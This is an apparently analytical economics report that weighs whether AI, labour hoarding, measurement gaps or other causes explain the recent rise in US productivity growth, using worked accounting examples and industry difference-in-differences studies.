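Luck's case therefore rests mainly on his comparison of industries. He used six measures of each industry's exposure to AI, one of them built from about two million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. None predicted where growth in hours worked slowed most after 2022 or where productivity growth sped up by 2024. But growth in hours slowed more in industries that had kept more surplus workers through 2021, and the link was statistically significant. When he put the measure of surplus workers into the same regression as each AI measure in turn, it still predicted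 the slowdown in hours, and no AI measure did.

This is good evidence that hoarding happened, but weaker evidence that AI had no effect. The industry data end in 2024. In early 2024 fewer than 5 percent of American firms used AI to produce goods or services, and Luck accepts that his test rules out only effects large enough to move whole industries by then. Errors in the data may also exaggerate the evidence for hoarding. If statisticians overcounted an industry's hours in 2021 and counted them correctly afterwards, the industry would look like a hoarder that later shed staff, even if its actual staffing had not changed.

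The size of the surplus is also a problem for the hoarding explanation. By Luck's figures, output per hour has grown by 2.4 percent a year since 2022, against 1.3 percent before, which adds up to about 4 percent of extra growth over nearly four years. If hoarding explains all of it, firms must have started with about 4 percent more hours than they needed. That is possible after a pandemic in which many employers had struggled to rehire, but each further year of fast growth would add another point to the surplus required.

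### Effort and timing

Luck also cites the San Francisco Fed's utilisation-adjusted TFP, which grew by only 0.07 percent over the four quarters to March 2026. It fell by 0.42 percent over the four quarters to June. Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, reached a similar result by his own calculation. He told the Chinese business news service Yicai that the gains in output per hour in 2024 and 2025 had not come from TFP, and that TFP growth had since turned negative (冯 2026, *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*).

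Luck presents the utilisation figures as independent support for his labour-hoarding explanation, but the two overlap. When a firm sheds idle staff, the average effort of the remaining staff rises, and the San Francisco Fed's adjustment is meant to remove that effect. The adjusted figure is therefore consistent with the hoarding explanation but is not separate evidence for it.

Near-zero growth over four quarters is not strong evidence that technology has stalled, either. If the adjusted series is about as noisy as output per hour, the average of four quarters has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so a reading of −0.42 percent is consistent with a true trend of 1 percent. Servers waiting for electricity also lower measured TFP. The BLS annual measure, which has no utilisation adjustment, is slightly stronger. Wichita Liberty's *America's Economic Engine Is Still Running* reports that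 it grew by 0.8 percent in 2025, compared with 0.6 percent a year from 2007 to 2019, which is still a small gain for a supposed technology boom.

The timing of the rise is a stronger objection to crediting AI. Carollo and colleagues conclude that the recent rise in productivity growth mostly predates generative AI and that AI's effect on the national figures has been small so far. Syverson dates the faster growth from mid-2022, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Economists at the Kansas City Fed also start the trend line they label as the generative AI period before that release, in the third quarter of 2022. By the start of 2024, the extra growth in Syverson's figures had added up to about 1 percent of output. If the 4.6 percent of firms then using AI had produced all of it, and had employed the same share of workers, they would have had to raise their output per hour by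 more than 20 percent on average. Call-centre staff in an earlier field study gained 14 percent, on work well suited to AI.

Something other than AI probably started the pickup. Syverson points to a rise in new businesses and job changes during the pandemic, which fits the timing. New businesses usually raise productivity, and people are still starting them at a higher rate than before the pandemic. The Congressional Research Service's *Productivity Growth* adds working from home, though economists still dispute whether it raised productivity at all. Neither source estimates how much of the 0.7 to 1.3 points these changes explain.

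Syverson defends the AI explanation by suggesting that another cause may have started the acceleration and AI may be contributing to it now. By 2025, AI investment was large enough to see in the national figures, and more firms were using AI tools. This could well be right, but it requires the original cause to have faded at about the rate that AI's effect grew, since overall growth has stayed between roughly 2 and 3 percent.

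### Furman's middle estimate

Furman credits AI with a small part of the gain. In the Yicai article, published in July 2026, he put average growth in output per hour since the end of 2019 at 2.1 percent a year, and guessed that AI had added about 0.5 points in total. Growth at 2.1 percent instead of 1.5 for six and a half years leaves output per hour almost 4 percent higher, so on his figures AI explains about an eighth of the extra growth. If AI's whole effect came after the start of 2024, it would have added about 0.2 points a year, a larger share of the recent pickup but still less than a third of even Syverson's gap.

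He explained why the effect might be small now and larger later. Some firms have hired people to work out how to use AI and have no extra output yet, so their productivity has fallen. Most firms have not begun to use it seriously. Perhaps 10 percent have learned how to use it and gained a lot. As more firms reach that stage, he expects growth in output per hour to settle at about 2.5 percent a year.

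He based his figure on judgement, not a published calculation, and gave no error range. In November he said the signs of higher productivity were visible "if you squint", debatable and not large. Still, his figure fits the other evidence better than either extreme. It is consistent with a pickup that began before generative AI and with the gains among companies that make and use the technology, and an effect of 0.2 points a year is too small to show up in Luck's regression.

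### What 2027 and 2028 could show

The rival explanations imply fairly similar things about the past few years but different things about the next two. Each row of the table assumes that one explanation accounts for most of the pickup.

| Main cause | Growth in output per hour, 2027–28 | Other signs to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Use of AI | About 2.5 percent or more | Adjusted TFP rises clearly; gains spread to heavy users of AI that do not sell it |
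| Building AI | Faster while spending rises, then slower | Growth follows data-centre spending, in whichever industries benefit from it |
| Release of hoarded labour | Back to about 1.3 percent | Hours grow faster again, most of all where firms had shed the most surplus staff |
| Staff and equipment working harder | Below trend for a time | Utilisation falls back while adjusted TFP stays weak |
| New businesses and working from home | Steady or slowly fading | Gains have little to do with an industry's use of AI |

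The prediction for AI construction is the most precise, because spending has to keep rising to keep adding to growth. Data-centre spending should reach 1.6 percent of GDP above trend by the end of 2026. In Furman's simulation, if it stays at that level, GDP ends 2028 about 0.45 percent higher than it would otherwise have been, only 0.15 percent more than the boom has already added. If spending instead grows by a further half a percent of GDP each year, GDP ends 2028 0.7 percent higher. If the building boom ends and the gains in AI shares disappear, growth is about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter of a point lower in the second.

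According to the Chinese report on the Fed staff paper, Morgan Stanley expects the large cloud companies to raise their capital spending from $946 billion in 2026 to $1.66 trillion in 2027, and then to only $1.77 trillion in 2028. The boost from construction would then be strong in 2027 and mostly gone a year later. If output per hour kept growing at 2.5 percent through 2028, construction could not be the main reason. There was a similar test after 2000, when computer spending slumped and productivity growth sped up.

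Growth in output per hour alone will not distinguish AI use from hoarding as explanations. The growth rates they predict differ by about 1.2 points a year, but with quarterly noise of 3 points, average growth over the eight quarters of 2027 and 2028 would have a standard error of about 1.1. A rebound in hours would be evidence for hoarding, but slow growth in hours would be only weak evidence against it, since immigration restrictions could also leave firms with fewer people to hire.

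The most useful evidence would be a repeat of Luck's regression with data from years when many firms were using AI. If exposure to AI began to predict productivity gains among industries that had never hoarded workers, that would be strong evidence against his explanation. But in 2026 the latest detailed industry figures he had were for 2024. On the same schedule, the figures for 2028 will be available in 2030.

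## Where could AI's contribution be missing from the official figures?

Tests of whether AI explains recent productivity growth rely on official figures for output, capital and hours, which don't record AI separately. If these figures also miss much of what AI adds, the weak TFP growth in 2026 is poor evidence that AI has done little.

Statisticians sort spending by type of product, and AI spending falls under several types. *Is Software Eating the World?* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2026) treats AI as a bundle of software, data and computing power, each of which already has a place in the accounts. A chip for a data centre counts as computer equipment, a chatbot that a bank builds for itself as software, and a monthly AI subscription as a service that the buyer uses up. The 2025 edition of the international rulebook, the System of National Accounts, lists AI as a distinct type of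 software, according to *Making AI Count* (Coyle and Poquiz, 2025). That will help measure the AI software that firms own. But surveys usually lump purchases of AI services together with other software services, so they don't show how much firms spend on renting AI.

### One subscription in the accounts

Suppose a law firm bills its clients $10 million a year and spends $2 million on rent, databases and other purchases. Its value added, or contribution to GDP, is $8 million. The firm then pays $200,000 a year to subscribe to an AI tool that drafts contracts. The national accounts treat the subscription as an intermediate input, something the firm uses up in producing its service, and subtract its cost from the firm's billings. The table gives three possible results, in millions of dollars.

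| | Billings | Purchases | Value added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the subscription | 10.0 | 2.0 | 8.0 |
| The tool changes nothing | 10.0 | 2.2 | 7.8 |
| The lawyers handle 5 percent more cases | 10.5 | 2.2 | 8.3 |
| Same cases in 5 percent fewer hours, billed by the hour | 9.5 | 2.2 | 7.3 |

If the tool changes nothing, the law firm's value added falls by $200,000. The AI company and its suppliers gain the same amount, so GDP stays the same as long as they are American. If the lawyers handle more cases, GDP rises by the full $500,000 of extra billings, though nothing in the accounts links the rise to AI.

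In the last row, clients get the same work, but billings fall because the lawyers charge by the hour. Statisticians calculate real output by dividing billings by a price index for legal services. If the index tracks the price of a finished case, it falls 5 percent, so real output is unchanged and output per hour rises. If it tracks the price of an hour, it doesn't change, so real output falls as much as hours do and the figures show no gain in output per hour. Coyle and Poquiz warn that faster legal work could lower recorded output even when clients do just as well.

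The national total may still include the gain, depending on who the client is. If the client is a manufacturer, its legal bill falls by $500,000 and its value added rises by the same amount, so the gain appears in a different industry. If the client is a family paying for a divorce, no other business records the saving. Errors in measuring sales between businesses therefore put gains in the wrong industry, while errors in measuring sales to households or foreign buyers can leave them out of the national total.

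### Prices that ignore quality

AI's own prices are also hard to measure. AI companies charge by the token, a chunk of text about three-quarters of a word long, and a token from a 2026 model is worth much more than one from 2023. No official price index allows for this. Bontadini and colleagues built a trial index from 21 model releases between March 2023 and March 2026, and left two unusual ones out of the trend. Posted prices fell by 24.5 percent a year. When they divided each price by the model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one number, the fall was 38.5 percent a year, with a range from 14 to 56 percent. Jonathan Haskel, one of the four economists behind the index, gives the fall as about 30 percent in a short summary of the work (Haskel 2026).

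The quality adjustment also depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. The Epoch index is scaled so that one model scores about 130 and a later one 150, but a scale with a different zero would have worked equally well. If two models cost the same and score 100 and 150, the adjusted price falls by a third. If 50 is subtracted from both scores, it falls by half. An index of the cheapest way to reach a fixed score would avoid this problem.

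Even a very inaccurate price index would have hidden little growth in 2025. Bontadini and colleagues put worldwide sales of AI software and services that year at $72 billion, about a quarter of a percent of American GDP. If all of it had been American output sold to households or abroad, where price errors don't cancel out, missing the whole 38.5 percent price fall would have lowered measured GDP growth by about 0.15 percentage points. Missing only the quality adjustment would have lowered it by about 0.07. The true error was smaller, because businesses bought most of these services. But the error grows with sales, which have risen very fast since.

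Public services are even harder to measure, because statisticians often value them at cost. If AI lets a tax office do the same work with fewer staff, its recorded output falls along with its costs. This can't explain weak American productivity growth, though, because the usual figures cover nonfarm business, which excludes government.

### Free and bundled tools

Many people use AI without paying for it. Coyle and Poquiz cite figures for May 2025 in which 15.5 million people subscribed to ChatGPT's standard paid service, about 4 percent of its 400 million weekly users. When a household plans a holiday with the free version, the national accounts record no purchase and omit the benefit. When an accountant uses the free version to write reports faster, the national accounts still include the extra reports. There is no AI purchase to subtract from the firm's output, so the gain appears as TFP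 growth at the firm and isn't attributed to AI.

Other AI comes inside software that firms already use, such as Microsoft 365 or Adobe Acrobat. Bontadini and colleagues estimate that firms paid an extra $110 billion for these AI features in 2025, more than the $72 billion that all buyers, including consumers, spent on standalone AI products. Ideally, statisticians would count a new feature as an improvement in quality, which lowers the software's quality-adjusted price, but they have no good measure of how much it improves the software.

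Firms often can't tell whether they use AI. Highfill and Samuels report that 24.6 percent of firms answered "don't know" in a Census Bureau survey covering 2020 to 2022, up from 6.7 percent in the survey for 2016 to 2018. They suggest that the bureau could remove that answer, but this wouldn't make the figures more accurate. Their other proposals, to ask the same questions every year and to agree on definitions that separate making AI from using it, are better. Coyle and Poquiz want statisticians to collect records of what AI services firms buy. Those records would be more useful than any survey of whether firms use AI, because a firm with one subscription gives the same answer as a firm with a thousand.

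### Renting instead of buying

In the 1990s firms had to buy computers to use them, so the machines appeared in the capital figures. According to BEA's *Early Estimates of AI's Economic Impact*, firms don't always need a large capital investment to adopt AI. They can rent it, and the length of the contract can determine how the accounts treat it. Under the 2025 rules, a software licence of a year or more is an asset of the firm that holds it, even if the software runs in the cloud. A law firm that signs a two-year licence is therefore investing, while one that pays for the same tool by the query is buying an intermediate input.

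Bontadini and colleagues argue that pay-as-you-go fees are rent on capital that another company owns. Leaving that capital out of the renter's accounts understates the renter's output, because the fee is subtracted, and also understates its inputs. The first effect lowers measured TFP and the second raises it. They expect the effect on output to be larger while adoption is growing fast.

In a simple case, however, the two effects cancel out. Suppose the law firm's $200,000 tool brings in exactly $200,000 of extra fees. Recorded value added stays at $8 million, and TFP is flat. If statisticians treated the firm's payment for the tool as rent on capital, value added would rise by 2.5 percent, but TFP would still be flat because the extra capital would account for the whole increase. The firm's output per hour would also rise by 2.5 percent, whereas it doesn't change under the present treatment.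 Comparisons of industries by output per hour therefore tend to understate what AI does for firms that rent it.

The weights in growth accounting can also shift gains from TFP to capital deepening, a misattribution that Soto and colleagues warn about. Statisticians usually calculate capital's share of income as whatever workers don't receive, so if AI makes firms more profitable, capital's weight rises. If capital per hour grows by 3 percent a year, raising the weight from 40 to 47 percent moves 0.2 percentage points of growth from TFP to capital deepening, even though firms have the same equipment either way. Workers' share of American output is at a record low, so this may explain a little of why TFP has grown so much more slowly than output per hour.

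### The productivity J-curve

Uncounted investment inside firms could hide a full point of growth a year, while none of the other gaps looks big enough to do so. A company that adopts AI seriously also has to pay people to retrain staff, redesign jobs and clean up its records when they could be serving customers. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, argue that this work is an investment because it pays off for years, but that the national accounts mostly treat it as an ordinary cost. Measured output leaves out the new asset, so productivity at first looks lower than it is. Later the asset helps produce things that statisticians do count, but they never counted the asset as an input, so productivity then looks higher than it is.

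In simplified form, the error is

error in measured TFP growth ≈ (R/Y) × growth of hidden capital − (H/Y) × growth of hidden investment

where Y is measured output, H is the year's uncounted investment and R is the income that the hidden capital earns.

An imaginary company with fixed staff and equipment can produce 100 units a year, and its technology never improves. It spends three years reorganising, giving up 2, 4 and then 2 units of output. This creates hidden capital that doesn't wear out and earns 20 percent a year, starting the year after it is built.

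| Year | Hidden investment | Hidden capital in use | Measured output | Measured TFP growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 100.0 | |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 98.0 | −2.0% |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 96.4 | −1.6% |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 99.2 | +2.9% |
| 4 | 0 | 8 | 101.6 | +2.4% |
| 5 | 0 | 8 | 101.6 | 0.0% |

In year 3 hidden investment falls from 4 to 2, which leaves 2 more units for customers. Hidden capital in use rises from 2 to 6, which adds another 0.8. Measured output grows by 2.9 percent, but counting any of that as TFP growth would be an error, because true TFP growth is zero throughout. The reorganisation looks like a failure in years 1 and 2 and a boom in years 3 and 4, but the company actually spent 8 units to earn 1.6 a year.

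Nobody records hidden investment, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues inferred it from share prices. If each dollar of computers on a firm's books goes with three dollars of stock market value, they treat most of the other two dollars as training and reorganisation that the books left out. After they adjusted for the hidden capital that goes with computer hardware and software, TFP at the end of 2017 was 15.9 percent above the official level. If that gap had built up evenly over 25 years, the official figures would have understated TFP growth by about 0.6 percentage points a year, more than half of the long-run American average.

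Share prices are a risky guide, however, because they also rise when firms gain market power or investors become too optimistic. In an AI bubble, economists using this method could infer huge hidden investments that firms never made.

### Could the errors be large enough?

When American productivity growth slowed in the mid-2000s, some economists suggested that the official figures were missing free online services and better products. An earlier version of the J-curve paper (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) cites Syverson's 2017 finding that such errors matter but are probably too small to explain the slowdown. If productivity growth is one percentage point a year slower for twelve years, output per hour ends up about 11 percent lower than it would have been. To account for that gap, the missing services and product improvements would have had to be worth about an eighth of recorded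 output.

Syverson's finding doesn't refute the J-curve, which concerns uncounted investment, but the J-curve also requires large sums. For the official figures to miss one point of growth in a year, uncounted investment has to rise by 1 percent of output, or about $240 billion in American nonfarm business. For them to miss a point every year for three years, it has to be about $720 billion a year higher by the third year than at the start, which is ten times the world's spending on AI software and services in 2025. That is possible, since office computers in the 1990s could cost far more to support than to buy, but firms would notice spending on that scale.

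The J-curve also fits almost any data, so a central bank can't learn much from it. Strong measured productivity growth can be explained by firms' investments starting to pay off, as Brynjolfsson concluded in February 2026, and weak growth by firms still investing. Soto and colleagues similarly write that the lack of a large national effect by 2026 "would not necessarily invalidate" later gains. They are right, because earlier technologies took years to pay off.

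### A test that could refute the J-curve

In the J-curve formula, hidden investment in retraining and reorganisation lowers measured growth only while that investment is rising. Once it levels off, the capital firms have built raises measured growth. So if hidden spending on AI levels off and measured TFP growth stays weak, the J-curve can't be the reason.

To run the test, economists would need to measure hidden spending directly, without inferring it from share prices or productivity. Surveys could ask firms how many staff hours they spend on fitting AI into their work and how much they pay consultants to help. EU KLEMS & INTANProd, an international database maintained by LUISS University in Rome, already includes estimates of similar spending on organisation and training. Economists could then predict that the industries that spent most on reorganising would have the weakest measured TFP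 growth while that spending was rising, and the strongest within, say, three years of its levelling off. If the heavy spenders did no better than other industries by then, the J-curve hypothesis would have failed for AI. Economists should publish the prediction before the data arrive, because afterwards it would be easy to extend the three-year lag to five.

The survey would also need a question about what staff were doing while output per hour was down. Labour hoarding produces the same dip and rebound, and differs only in that staff are idle or underused during the dip instead of learning new systems.

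### AI under the name of software

Some of AI's contribution may already be in the official figures as software. *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2026) separates the industries that create software from those that use it. AI can make the creators more productive and give the users more intangible capital. Output per hour in American nonfarm business grew by about 2 percent a year from 2017 to 2024, and software and software research together contributed half of that. They also contributed half of the 1.2-point pickup from the 2012–2017 pace, according to an abstract from MS2Discovery, a Canadian research institute that invited Haskel to speak. Software-producing industries make up only about 6 percent of the nonfarm economy but contributed more than 40 percent of the pickup in TFP growth.

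These large contributions come mostly from official data and don't depend on share prices. But they cover all software, including payroll systems and accounting packages, and the pickup began in 2017, five years before ChatGPT. Bontadini and colleagues estimate that AI will eventually raise annual growth in output per hour by up to one percentage point in the United States and about 0.3 points in Europe. They assume that AI will follow the recent path of investment in software and other intangible capital, so their estimate isn't evidence that AI caused the recent growth.

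Falling AI prices don't guarantee a large contribution to growth either. In their study of AI prices, the same economists examined nine industries in twelve countries over 1998–2007 and 2011–2019. When an input became cheaper, firms used more of it, but not enough to raise its share of their costs. In a simulation in which IT prices fall by 10 percent a year, IT's share of costs drops to zero within 30 years because other work remains. If drafting a contract becomes free, for example, a lawyer still has to negotiate it, which limits how many contracts the firm can finish. The data predate generative AI, and the economists accept that AI could change how firms combine tasks, which would make this pattern a poor guide.

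They also looked for signs that AI was spreading beyond the companies that make it. The share of American income going to software and IT equipment has risen sharply since 2017, but only modestly outside the software-producing industries. When they counted other industries' payments for cloud services as rent on capital, much as in the law firm example, the share in those industries was noticeably higher. Those payments covered both AI and ordinary computing and storage, which the data don't separate.

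## Can comparisons between industries and firms identify AI's effect sooner?

If AI is raising productivity, productivity should grow faster in industries that use AI heavily than in industries that hardly use it. Economists can look for that gap without waiting for the national trend to change. A recession or a change in interest rates affects most industries at once, so much of its effect cancels out when an economist subtracts one group's growth from another's. Stiroh used this kind of comparison to test whether computers caused the productivity surge of the late 1990s. Economists studying AI usually use difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in a less affected one.

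### A small example

Suppose that after AI arrived, annual growth in output per hour rose from 2.0 to 3.5 percent among heavy users and from 1.0 to 1.8 percent among light users.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | 2.0 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Light users | 1.0 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| Gap | 1.0 | 1.7 | 0.7 |

After AI arrived, heavy users grew 1.7 points faster than light users, but they were already growing a point faster before, so not all of that gap can be attributed to AI. Heavy users' growth rose by 1.5 points, but light users' growth also rose, by 0.8 points, so something else was probably helping everyone. Subtracting the light users' increase from the heavy users' gives a difference-in-differences estimate of 0.7 points.

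That figure is right only if growth in the two groups would have changed by the same amount without AI. Economists call this assumption parallel trends, and nobody can check it directly. Suppose heavy users are mostly office businesses, and working from home would have added 0.4 points to their growth anyway. AI's effect would then be 0.3 points, less than half the estimate.

### The Bureau of Economic Analysis study

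In February 2026 Highfill and Samuels applied the method to official growth accounts for 61 private industries. They treated 1998 to 2021 as the period before AI and 2022 to 2023 as the period after its arrival, because public interest in AI, measured by Google searches, rose sharply in 2022.

To rank industries, Highfill and Samuels used the Census Bureau's Annual Business Survey, which samples about 230,000 employers. The answer choices for the survey's AI question changed from year to year. One version asked whether firms used AI a lot, somewhat, a little or not at all, and another asked whether they had tested it or put it to use. Highfill and Samuels therefore reduced every answer to yes or no, counting firms that had only tested AI as users and firms that answered "don't know" as non-users. By this measure, 3.4 percent of firms used AI in 2018 and 5.2 percent in 2022.

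Consistent survey results on AI use exist for only 19 broad sectors, so a film studio gets the same score as a data-hosting company. Highfill and Samuels call a sector AI-intensive if it ranks in the top quarter for AI use. In 2022 those sectors were information, real estate and rental, professional and technical services, company head offices, and education, which cover 11 of the 61 industries. A sector could qualify with only 7.1 percent of its firms reporting that they used AI.

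Their regression has the form

growth in industry i in year t = industry effect + year effect + β × (1 if the industry is AI-intensive and the year is after 2021, otherwise 0) + error

The industry effect captures lasting differences between industries, and the year effect captures anything that moves all industries together. The remaining term, β, is the difference-in-differences.

They estimated β for 38 outcomes. Three are growth in TFP, labour productivity and output. Another 16 compare jobs, hours and pay between workers of different ages and education levels, and 19 are the contributions of various inputs to output. The table gives the main results in percentage points a year.

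| | Heavy users, to 2021 | Heavy users, 2022–23 | Light users, to 2021 | Light users, 2022–23 | Difference-in-differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TFP growth | 0.75 | 2.01 | 0.47 | −0.41 | 2.15 |
| Labour productivity growth | 2.91 | 2.99 | 1.24 | 0.02 | 1.30 |
| Output growth | 4.03 | 5.29 | 1.00 | 2.97 | −0.72 |
| Contribution of labour | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.07 | 0.94 | −0.76 |
| Contribution of purchased inputs | 1.26 | 1.63 | 0.13 | 2.14 | −1.65 |
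| Contribution of capital | 1.29 | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.30 | −0.46 |

The TFP result is significant at the 1 percent level and the labour productivity result at the 10 percent level. Highfill and Samuels interpret the pattern as a sign that AI raises productivity and saves on inputs, including labour. Of the 38 outcomes, 17 were significant at the 10 percent level, compared with about four expected by chance, though many of them overlap.

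But labour productivity growth hardly changed among heavy users. Almost all of the 1.30-point gap came from light users, whose productivity growth stopped. The finding that AI saves labour has the same weakness, because labour's contribution rose slightly among heavy users but jumped from 0.07 to 0.94 points among light users, whose output growth also tripled. Light users include hotels, restaurants and transport companies, which were rehiring after the pandemic. In the regression, the results of that hiring would appear as effects of AI.

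The gain of 1.26 points in heavy users' own TFP growth is harder to dismiss, but the full 2.15-point effect is implausibly large. Over two years it adds up to about 4.3 percent. If firms using AI produced a fifth of output in these sectors, their productivity would have had to rise by more than 20 percent to account for this, and ChatGPT existed for only 13 months of the period. Highfill and Samuels also found that heavy users of AI added less IT hardware, relative to their past, than other industries did, which they call "a bit of a puzzle".

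Highfill and Samuels found that in AI-intensive industries, hours worked by people under 25 rose relative to hours worked by those aged 25 to 44, by 2.8 points a year compared with other industries, while the younger group's relative pay fell. These results differ from the common fear that AI replaces beginners first, but Highfill and Samuels do not treat them as conclusive.

### What happens when one sector changes

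Highfill and Samuels then ranked sectors by their AI use in 2018 instead of 2022, changing nothing else. Four of the five AI-intensive sectors stayed the same, but finance and insurance replaced education.

| | Ranked by use in 2022 | Ranked by use in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| TFP growth | 2.15 (standard error 0.60) | 0.91 (0.99) |
| Labour productivity growth | 1.30 (0.70) | 0.55 (0.59) |
| Contribution of labour | −0.76 (0.24) | −0.86 (0.25) |

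Neither productivity result is significant under the 2018 ranking. The 95 percent range for TFP runs from about −1.0 to 2.8 points, which includes both zero and the original estimate. The result for young workers is no longer significant either. The labour-saving result holds, though the doubt about post-pandemic hiring remains.

Like Stiroh's measure of IT use, the 2018 ranking predates the growth it is meant to explain, so it is better protected against reverse causation. The 2022 ranking relies on answers covering 2020 to 2022, a period that overlaps with that growth, so an industry that spent its profits from a good year on AI could count as a heavy user. But in 2018 AI mostly meant things like speech recognition and sales forecasting, and the industries that bought those tools early may not be the ones that took up chatbots. Neither ranking supports a firm conclusion, and Highfill and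 Samuels call their results preliminary. They gave every industry equal weight regardless of size, and they could not separate companies that make AI from companies that use it.

Another useful check would be to rerun the regression with a false start date, such as the end of the 2008–09 recession. If the same sectors also pulled ahead then, the 2022–23 gap probably reflects how they recover from slumps.

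These comparisons can still detect an effect sooner than tests of the national trend. National growth averaged over two years has a standard error of about 1.1 points, while the comparison's estimate for labour productivity had a standard error of 0.70 over the same period. National growth would have to be averaged over about 18 quarters to be that precise. With a standard error of 0.70, economists would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 1.7-point gap between heavy users of AI and the rest. If heavy users produced 30 percent of output and nobody else gained, that gap would add half a point to national growth, and tests of the national trend could take more than 50 years to detect a rise that small.

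The real advantage is smaller than it appears. The 0.70 rests on only five AI-intensive sectors, and standard errors tend to be too low when so few groups are affected. The study also came out more than four years after its break date, with data that stopped at 2023.

### Newer industry figures

Official figures for 2024 give some support to the idea that heavy AI users are ahead. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total factor productivity and related data, 2024* (2025) shows TFP rising in all five sectors that Highfill and Samuels ranked as AI-intensive in 2022, and in seven of the other fourteen. The simple average of TFP growth was 1.3 percent for the five and 0.6 percent for the rest. That 0.7-point lead is not far above these sectors' lead of about 0.3 points before 2022, although the two agencies' measures are not identical.

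The lead also depends on how industries are ranked by AI intensity. TFP fell 0.8 percent in finance and rose 1.2 percent in education, so under the 2018 ranking the averages are 0.9 and 0.7 percent, and the lead almost disappears. The year's largest gains were in retailing (6.0 percent) and farming (4.2 percent), neither of which is AI-intensive under either ranking.

Professional and technical services, a heavy user of AI, does stand out over a longer period. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity for Major Industries* (2025) reports that TFP added 0.3 points a year more to private output growth in 2019–24 than in 2007–19, and that this sector supplied 0.2 of those points. The sector includes lawyers, engineers and software consultants, whose work suits AI. But the period starts three years before ChatGPT, and the release doesn't break the gain down by year to show when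 it occurred.

TFP rose in fewer industries in 2025 than in 2024, while more firms adopted AI. It rose in 7 of 19 major industries in 2025, according to the opening of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' November 2026 release, as carried by Targeted News Service. The previous release counted 13 of 21 for 2024, but it listed manufacturing as a whole and also its two parts. Counting manufacturing once gives 12 of 19, which is probably the fairer comparison. The Bureau had already reported in March that TFP growth in private nonfarm business slowed in both 2024 and 2025.

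Wholesale trade led the gains in 2025, and it is not an AI-intensive sector either. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs by Industry* (2026) reports that wholesalers' output rose 3.1 percent while their hours fell 1.2 percent, so output per hour rose 4.4 percent. Some of this was recovery, since output had fallen 1.0 percent and TFP 1.2 percent the year before. Wholesalers may well use AI to forecast orders and plan deliveries, but one year's figures aren't enough to separate any effect of AI from a rebound in trade.

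### Growth in a few industries

The clearest gains are in the information sector, which includes publishing, broadcasting, telecoms and data centres. The FRED Blog reports that output per worker there grew by 13.7 percent in the year to the second quarter of 2026, compared with 2.2 percent in the whole economy. The averages since 2010 were 7.7 and 1.2 percent. Growth was therefore 6.0 points above average in the information sector and about 1 point above in the whole economy.

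The information sector has only 1.8 percent of American jobs, but it produces roughly 7 percent of output because its output per worker is about four times the average. Six extra percentage points of growth there add about 0.4 points to the national rate, so the sector alone could explain more than 40 percent of the national pickup in output per worker. Much of that contribution may come from selling AI rather than using it.

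Morgan Stanley estimated in November 2026 that 12 industries with high exposure to AI produced about 83 percent of American productivity growth, while the other 52 grew weakly or shrank, according to the Chinese financial news report *美国约83%的生产率增长来自12个高AI暴露行业 其余52个行业增长乏力甚至萎缩* (中金在线, 2026). Another Chinese news service, 智通财经, put the share at nearly nine-tenths. It also explained that the bank measured productivity as output per employee, so longer working hours would count as a productivity gain.

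A large share of growth from exposed industries is evidence of AI's effect only if the share was smaller before AI. Some of these industries have grown quickly for decades. The information sector has grown by an average of 7.7 percent a year since 2010, and most of that growth came before ChatGPT. If the sector had made up 7 percent of output throughout, it would have supplied more than 40 percent of the whole economy's growth in output per worker. The true share was somewhat lower because the sector was smaller in the early 2010s. To test for AI's effect, Morgan Stanley would need to show how much the 12 industries' share rose after 2022.

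财联社's *海外研选日报1109* (2026), a daily digest of investment bank research, reports that the gains came mainly from higher output and capital deepening, with early signs of AI replacing workers in some areas. A boom in data centres would produce capital deepening in a few technology-heavy industries even if the data centres' customers had gained nothing yet.

### What firms report

Surveys of firms produce results sooner than industry accounts and can include direct questions about AI. In *AI, Productivity, and Work*, published by the Federal Reserve Banks of Atlanta and Richmond, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) report on a survey of executives at typical American firms and find that AI use is widespread but shallow. Executives said that AI had already raised productivity and expected larger gains, especially in finance and highly skilled services. The measured gains were smaller than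 the ones executives perceived.

Executives may be exaggerating, but their perceptions can also differ from the measurements when both are accurate. Suppose an accountant finishes a report in four hours instead of five. Her manager notices that she is 25 percent faster at that task, but if the firm has no more reports to write and keeps her on the same hours, its sales per employee do not change. The gain becomes measurable only when the firm wins more clients or cuts paid hours. Baslandze and colleagues found small effects on employment overall, with larger cuts at bigger firms and a shift from clerical to technical jobs, so most firms had not yet used the saved time to reduce staff.

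Executives also have to estimate how productive their firms would have been without AI, which they can't observe. A manager who chose the tool has a reason to overstate its benefits. Executives' answers are better evidence of which firms use AI, and for what, than of how much it affects growth.

Baslandze and colleagues also found that most firms using AI rent it from outside providers and have added little capital of their own. Official labour productivity figures tend to understate the gains of firms that rent AI.

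Earnings calls, the quarterly calls between company executives and investors, are the quickest evidence. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) found that companies increasingly mention AI when they discuss productivity on these calls, although its effects are unclear in the national data. This shows where companies think gains are possible, but it is weak evidence that the gains exist. Investors have rewarded companies connected with AI, so an executive who is cutting costs for ordinary reasons may prefer to credit AI.

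### Early adopters and competing rankings

Firms and industries that adopt AI early were usually different before they adopted it. In the Bureau of Economic Analysis study, output in the heavy-use industries grew four times as fast as in the others before 2022. Difference-in-differences removes a lead that would have stayed constant without AI, but not one that would have widened anyway. For example, a software company might hire a talented manager and buy AI tools in the same month, and the manager's improvements would then look like an effect of AI.

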